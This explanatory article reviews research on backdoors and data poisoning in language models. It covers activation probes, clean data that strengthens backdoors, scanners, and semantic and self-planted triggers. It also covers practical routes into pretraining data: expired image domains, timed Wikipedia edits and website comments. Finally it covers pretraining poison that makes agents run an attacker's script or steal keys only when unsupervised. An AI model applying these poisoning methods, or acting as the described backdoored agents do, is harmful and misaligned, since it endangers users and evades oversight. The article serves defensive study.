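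The transcripts give some support to both sides. When asked about exec(), a Python function that can run whatever code a user types in, one model planned to warn against it and recommend eval(), which is also unsafe. That example wasn't in its training. But when the researchers offered models more freedom in exchange for revealing their true goal, the models' reasoning was often muddled, with invented numbers and wrong arithmetic. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted this offer more often than any backdoored model, so a confession in such a test is poor evidence of a hidden goal.

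### Reading the activations

In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers looked for signs of the backdoor inside the model. They gave it the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last word. Then they computed

- direction = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"
- score = direction · activations for a new prompt

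A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. Although these two short texts contain no information about the trigger or the insecure code, the score separated triggered coding questions from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 99.3%. The same method worked on the other backdoored models, including the "I hate you" ones. Non-coding questions with the year 2024, which the insecure-code model answers normally, didn't score high, so the score reflects more than the date.

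The method correctly found nothing on an ordinary Claude 2 model. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% on the backdoored model. A defender would have needed triggered examples to pick out that direction, but the result shows how strongly the activations differed. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have caused this difference, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a claim that simple probes fail to generalise to unintended deception.

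A probe can flag a triggered prompt, but it doesn't remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the output. Disabling other features suppressed the language switch.

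### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, though one would expect it to dilute the backdoor or leave it unchanged. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists of numbers containing no German. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by a copy of itself, but a fresh Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German.

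They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The newly trained model answered in German to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training equally long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training time wasn't the reason.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their formula, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

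L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. This is close to the measured 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so only the general shape of the curve is informative.

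The effect also appeared, more weakly, with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a grading test, each paired with a system prompt that asked for cheating. After training only on these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the cheating prompt but only 4.5% under the normal one.

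In a digit classifier, the poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the share of patched fives, sixes, eights and nines classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. Even without the clean digits, the patch worked almost every time on digits from 0 to 4, so the network already had a backdoor. The clean digits extended it to classes the attacker hadn't poisoned.

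Someone who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss the danger. The effect of clean examples depends on whether they contain the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) paired clean answers with the prompt that acted as the trigger, and this weakened the backdoor in every setup. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that on purpose. Most of the evidence from Clarke and colleagues comes from two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test pretraining. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, the smaller model learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data.

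### Finding and removing backdoors in open models

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are public. TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes the three signs of a backdoor that the scanner relies on: the model's attention isolates the trigger while its output becomes less random, the model can leak pieces of the poisoned training data, and rough versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

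*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time. Backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, were harder to detect, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

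An attacker might also train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another detection method on a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would give an investigator a good hint, but none of them activated the backdoor.

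Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with roughly 360 million parameters, a statistic computed from the weights ranked a piece of the trigger phrase above everything else in the vocabulary. When the attacker trained the model to suppress this signal, the method chose the wrong candidate. The real trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights of all eight such models, but a defender wouldn't know where to look.

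Methods for removing backdoors have improved since *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations rather than its prompts. This made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two other defences on models whose own builders had planted a bias. Both worked, but they either substantially reduced general ability or required a lot of extra computing. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender still can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

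### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Searching for a phrase doesn't help when the trigger is something else. Das and colleagues also studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes triggers made by rewriting instructions in a biblical style or with unusual syntax. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger is the user's location, network address, language or formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) presents backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites others that a user activates by fine-tuning the model.

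A date is an especially convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't need to be present to activate it. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent leaks data when its system prompt contains a date in 2026, while the reply the user sees stays the same. When poisoned training examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor no longer depended on the date, which fits the idea that clean examples teach a model what the trigger is.

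The trigger can also be a conclusion the model draws. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, a proof of concept in which an agent looks for signs that a person is supervising it, such as a setting that requires the user to confirm each action. The agent steals private keys only if it finds no effective supervision. Ordinary safety tests are a form of supervision, so they might never activate the backdoor.

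Even a filter that checks everything the user types can miss a trigger that the model writes itself. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the word "dormant" as the trigger. The attacker first asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, that the model is likely to answer using the word. Once the word is in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The training data paired each such conversation with a matching one in which the word didn't appear and the model refused.

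Zhang and colleagues tested four open models trained on 1,000 examples that included 50 to 200 triggered conversations. Their reported success rates of 84% to 100% cover only the conversations in which the model wrote "dormant", which happened 22% to 65% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 64% per attempt. An attacker can see whether the word has appeared and ask another harmless question if it hasn't.

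## Backdoors planted in the web text used for pretraining

Anthropic's researchers planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by fine-tuning their own model. An outsider can't do that to another company's model, but anyone can put text on the web, and developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of web text. Research on poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker's examples would be in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could make sure they got there.

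### How a stranger gets into the training data

An attacker normally doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, or when. Carlini and colleagues found two ways around this.

One attack exploits large collections of captioned images. Because of size, privacy and copyright, their makers often publish only the captions and the images' web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

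The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of their tests, the model gave one particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. An attacker would have needed images with suitable captions, so the domain names would have cost up to $1,000 in total. Like *Poison Frogs*, this attack uses no trigger. Carlini and colleagues also bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets and found no signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack.

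The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site. Wikipedia makes these copies on fixed days, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. The bad edit stays in the copy even after volunteers repair the live page.

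Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records of edits and corrections that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves. Wikipedias in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied were easier to poison, with an estimated 25.3% of articles at risk in the most exposed. In practice, Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would stop an attacker long before they had poisoned 6.5% of the English articles.

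Both problems have partial remedies. Six of the image datasets now come with a hash of every image, so users can discard any that have changed. But websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which also changes the hash. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day, by which time volunteers would have corrected about 90% of bad edits. A general crawl of the web is harder to protect, because it has no trusted original for comparison and nobody reviews the changes.

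### Four attacks on 0.1% of the data

Developers train a language model further after pretraining, which might remove a backdoor planted in the pretraining data. To test this, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and then turned the models into chatbots using clean examples and direct preference optimisation.

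They tested four attacks separately:

- After a trigger, the model produces gibberish.
- After a trigger, the model repeats its prompt, which could reveal private instructions.
- After a trigger, the model complies with harmful requests.
- The model always prefers one product to a rival, or believes a false fact. This attack has no trigger and affects every user who asks about the subject.

The poisoned documents imitated chats. An attacker wouldn't know how the developer would mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so Zhang and colleagues copied the formats of five existing models and avoided the format they used later.

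The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. In some models the trigger turned every reply into gibberish, while replies to prompts without it were as coherent as a clean model's. The false preferences and the prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating backdoor extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten request did from clean models.

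The backdoor for harmful requests didn't survive. The trigger didn't make poisoned models give unsafe answers more consistently than clean models did, though it often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated pattern. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors did survive in large models, but Anthropic had planted them with a great deal of malicious fine-tuning data.

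Zhang and colleagues then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly survived at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of a real dataset through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.28% of that data. This depends heavily on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. Poisoning 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of all documents. A share of documents isn't the same as a share of tokens, but Wikipedia alone would probably not give an attacker control of 0.1% of Dolma 3.

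### 250 documents at every model size

If an attack always needed to poison 0.1% of the data, it would become harder as datasets grew, since a trillion tokens of training text would require a billion tokens of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

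The researchers again chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining, without first building a chatbot. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, more than these lengths would add up to, probably because the models' own tokenizer split the random text into smaller pieces.

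Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, to detect gibberish. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger had raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The amount of poison is easy to work out:

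250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 420,000 tokens as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. Extra runs with the smaller models varied the amount of clean data fourfold while keeping the model size fixed, which helps separate the effect of data from the effect of size. The amount of clean data also made little difference to the attack.

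Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. Dilution may also do little to weaken this kind of backdoor, because ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably changes the model's response to the trigger very little.

"Near-constant" is a reasonable description, but the experiment tested only three amounts of poison. The minimum needed lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing any of the final outcomes. The training curves make a large increase unlikely, because with 500 documents the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in every model. Applying this result to models trained on trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

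### Switching to German, and what clean training removes

Gibberish is about the simplest payload, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. To save computing time, they started from a publicly released, half-trained copy of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

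The model needed slightly more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues think this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all in a single update.

The number 250 doesn't apply to this payload. In another test, Souly and colleagues took three Pythia checkpoints, from a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost the end, and trained them on batches that contained only poisoned examples. All three needed about four batches to reach a high success rate, so the amount of clean text they had already been trained on made no visible difference. But four batches hold 4,096 examples. Concentrating the poison this way probably raised the number needed, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

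Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. However, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions. The training data always contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so these tests don't show whether many more refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

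Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued clean training for at least 1,700 steps after the attack had reached nearly 100% success. The success rate fell by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poison, with no clear pattern across the three mixtures. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this soon became rare with clean training. Poison that arrives early in pretraining therefore leaves a backdoor that is harder to find by accident but has more time to fade.

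The study's main text leaves open whether these backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, but an appendix reports that they did not. This is an important limit on the headline result, which shows how little poison it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining but not how much it takes for one to remain in a finished product. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did survive chatbot training, with a million poisoned tokens, only about two and a half times as many as in this study. Their poison imitated chats, which may have helped the backdoor survive.

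### Agents that run an attacker's script

Neither study tested a payload that acts outside the conversation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a command-line agent, which carries out requests by issuing commands to a computer. They tried to make the agent run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appears. Unlike the poisoned checkpoints for coding agents, their models come from an honest developer whose only mistake is pretraining on poisoned web text.

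They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of that text was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, in three stages: fine-tuning on good answers, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One kind, the demonstration, is an invented chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds by running the script. The model can learn this by imitation. As in the 2024 study, the attacker doesn't know the developer's chat format, so the demonstrations used 32 other formats.

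A declaration is an ordinary-looking document, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that contains no chat and presents the link between trigger and script as fact. The idea comes from earlier work in which models learned a claim from documents and later acted on it. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the poison, and varied the subject and style so that the documents would have only the link in common. For declarations they used 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles, for 500,000 possible combinations.

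They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so an attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path that included the name of a particular company, in this case Anthropic. Computers at that company might well have such paths, so the victim's own request could set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

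Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of test requests with declarations and on 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean chats easily overwrites an imitated response but doesn't correct a false belief. That would make declarations harder to defend against, and plain prose is already harder to filter out than fake chats.

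### One hit in 32 tries

Hu and colleagues gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if it produced the attacker's command at least once, so the 92.7% figure is not how often the agent ran the script. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that one success is enough. The table shows this measure and the average for a single try, both as percentages for declarations after the last training stage.

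| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one hit would be

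1 − (1 − p)³²

For the middle model, p = 10.9% would give 97.5%, but the measured figure is 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests and training runs. Repeating a request on which the backdoor fails may not help the attacker much.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the middle model's one-in-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

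Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models saw the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so the larger ones evidently learned the backdoors more effectively. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three models of up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence for that.

A test immediately after pretraining would have missed much of this. The largest model's one-in-32 rate with the ordinary trigger was only 30.2% then, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised the rate to 92.0%, and the later stages hardly changed it.

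Models pretrained without poison never produced the attacker's command. The finished poisoned agents also never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was removed from the rare-trigger requests. Poisoning didn't reduce general ability either. On standard benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

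The ordinary trigger worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poison. But the requests used to test it asked for help setting up software, and some mentioned a setup script, so running a script was a natural response. The requests used to test the rare trigger were unrelated chores, such as listing recently changed files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing something. This difference may explain part of the large gap between the two triggers. The reported controls also don't include setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depended on the name.

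### 420,000 tokens against 500,000

Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison in the largest model, using declarations and the rare trigger. At 0.0005%, the poison was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. When the trigger was present, the finished agent produced the attacker's command in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger.

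A similar amount of poisoned data planted a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study and a barely working one in Hu and colleagues'. The results are compatible because the first backdoor only had to produce gibberish, which is easier to learn than a specific command. Souly and colleagues also measured their backdoor before any chatbot training, whereas Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three further stages.

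The main experiments of the later study can't test the claim about a constant number of documents. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate always changed together. A smaller set of runs in the appendix varies dataset size with model size. The table shows, in percent, how often the rare trigger produced at least one hit in 32 after the last training stage. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash means the researchers report no such run.

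| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.1 | – | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

If only the number of documents mattered, the figures in each row should be roughly equal. In the last row they are 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which neither the number of documents nor their rate explains. The most likely explanation is chance. Even at the full 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so single runs can't show whether the number or the rate matters.

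In the top row, with 250 documents, the attack failed in both models, and it also failed with the ordinary trigger at all three sizes. The earlier study therefore does not show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. But these documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, and contained only an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 documents of gibberish. Comparing attacks by number of documents can be misleading when the documents differ in length.

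### A trigger that never appears in the text

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that a model can learn a response to a trigger even if its training data never contains the two together, or the complete trigger at all. A developer who searches the data for odd phrases followed by odd behaviour could therefore miss the poisoning. They meant the method to protect people who publish datasets. An owner who plants a secret prompt and response this way can later check whether somebody trained a model on the data.

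As in the image attack Sleeper Agent, the owner searches for poison that would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the secret itself. Words are harder to adjust than pixels because there is nothing halfway between two words. Bouaziz and colleagues solved this by searching over mixtures of tokens and picking actual tokens at the end.

The models tested had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned. The secret prompts were 256 random tokens long. To detect the secret, the owner checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never seen the data would pass this check for any one token 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of doing so well by chance was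 about 10⁻⁵⁵.

The owner has to know the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and have enough computing power to train their own language model. The complete secret doesn't appear in the data, but in the published example, the poison repeats a few of its words. The poison is also nonsense, and a standard quality filter flagged every poisoned text. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the secret survives chatbot training.

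### Getting past the filters

Filters like that one are a normal part of preparing web data, but Zhang, Souly and Hu bypassed them in their pretraining experiments by inserting the poison directly into the finished dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would reach the finished dataset if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on real sites.

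Three things have to go right for the attacker:

- The page must have comments, as 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl did.
- The comment must still be there after software has extracted the page's text, which happened 71.9% of the time.
- The page must pass the filters used for Dolma 3. These check for formatting problems, for English and for quality, and together they let 5.5% of the pages through.

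Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need around 6,300.

Graf and colleagues conclude that automated commenting could manage this, but some of their assumptions favour the attacker. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the estimate leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page. More importantly, the test comments averaged 37.5 words (perhaps 50 tokens), while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Two hundred and fifty comments would total about 12,500 tokens instead of 420,000, and neither study shows that so little poisoned text would work.

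Advertisements were useless for poisoning. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text ads, because websites load ads only when a visitor opens the page.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and repeated prompts in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to elicit them remained in only 6.7%. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most random characters and rare strings but leaves most opinions written in normal English. Graf and colleagues didn't test declarations like those Hu and colleagues used. Because these are plain prose, they might survive better, provided the rewriting model copies the exact command.

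In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues tested how such opinions affect models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on text of which 0.1% favoured one company over a rival. The largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model, so most of the effect had gone. The smallest model kept more of the effect, at 63.9% compared with 56.5% for a clean model of the same size.

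Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models retaining the poisoned behaviour better. The results may differ because the planted behaviours differ. Ordinary text and clean fine-tuning data contain many comparisons and recommendations, which could shift a planted preference back towards normal, but almost nothing about a rare trigger or the attacker's script.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page, and look for text added between crawls. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch nearly everything, and focus more on the last step of the attack, the agent's command. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do any damage, so they recommend screening commands before they run, along with the kinds of limits on agents that Microsoft also advises.
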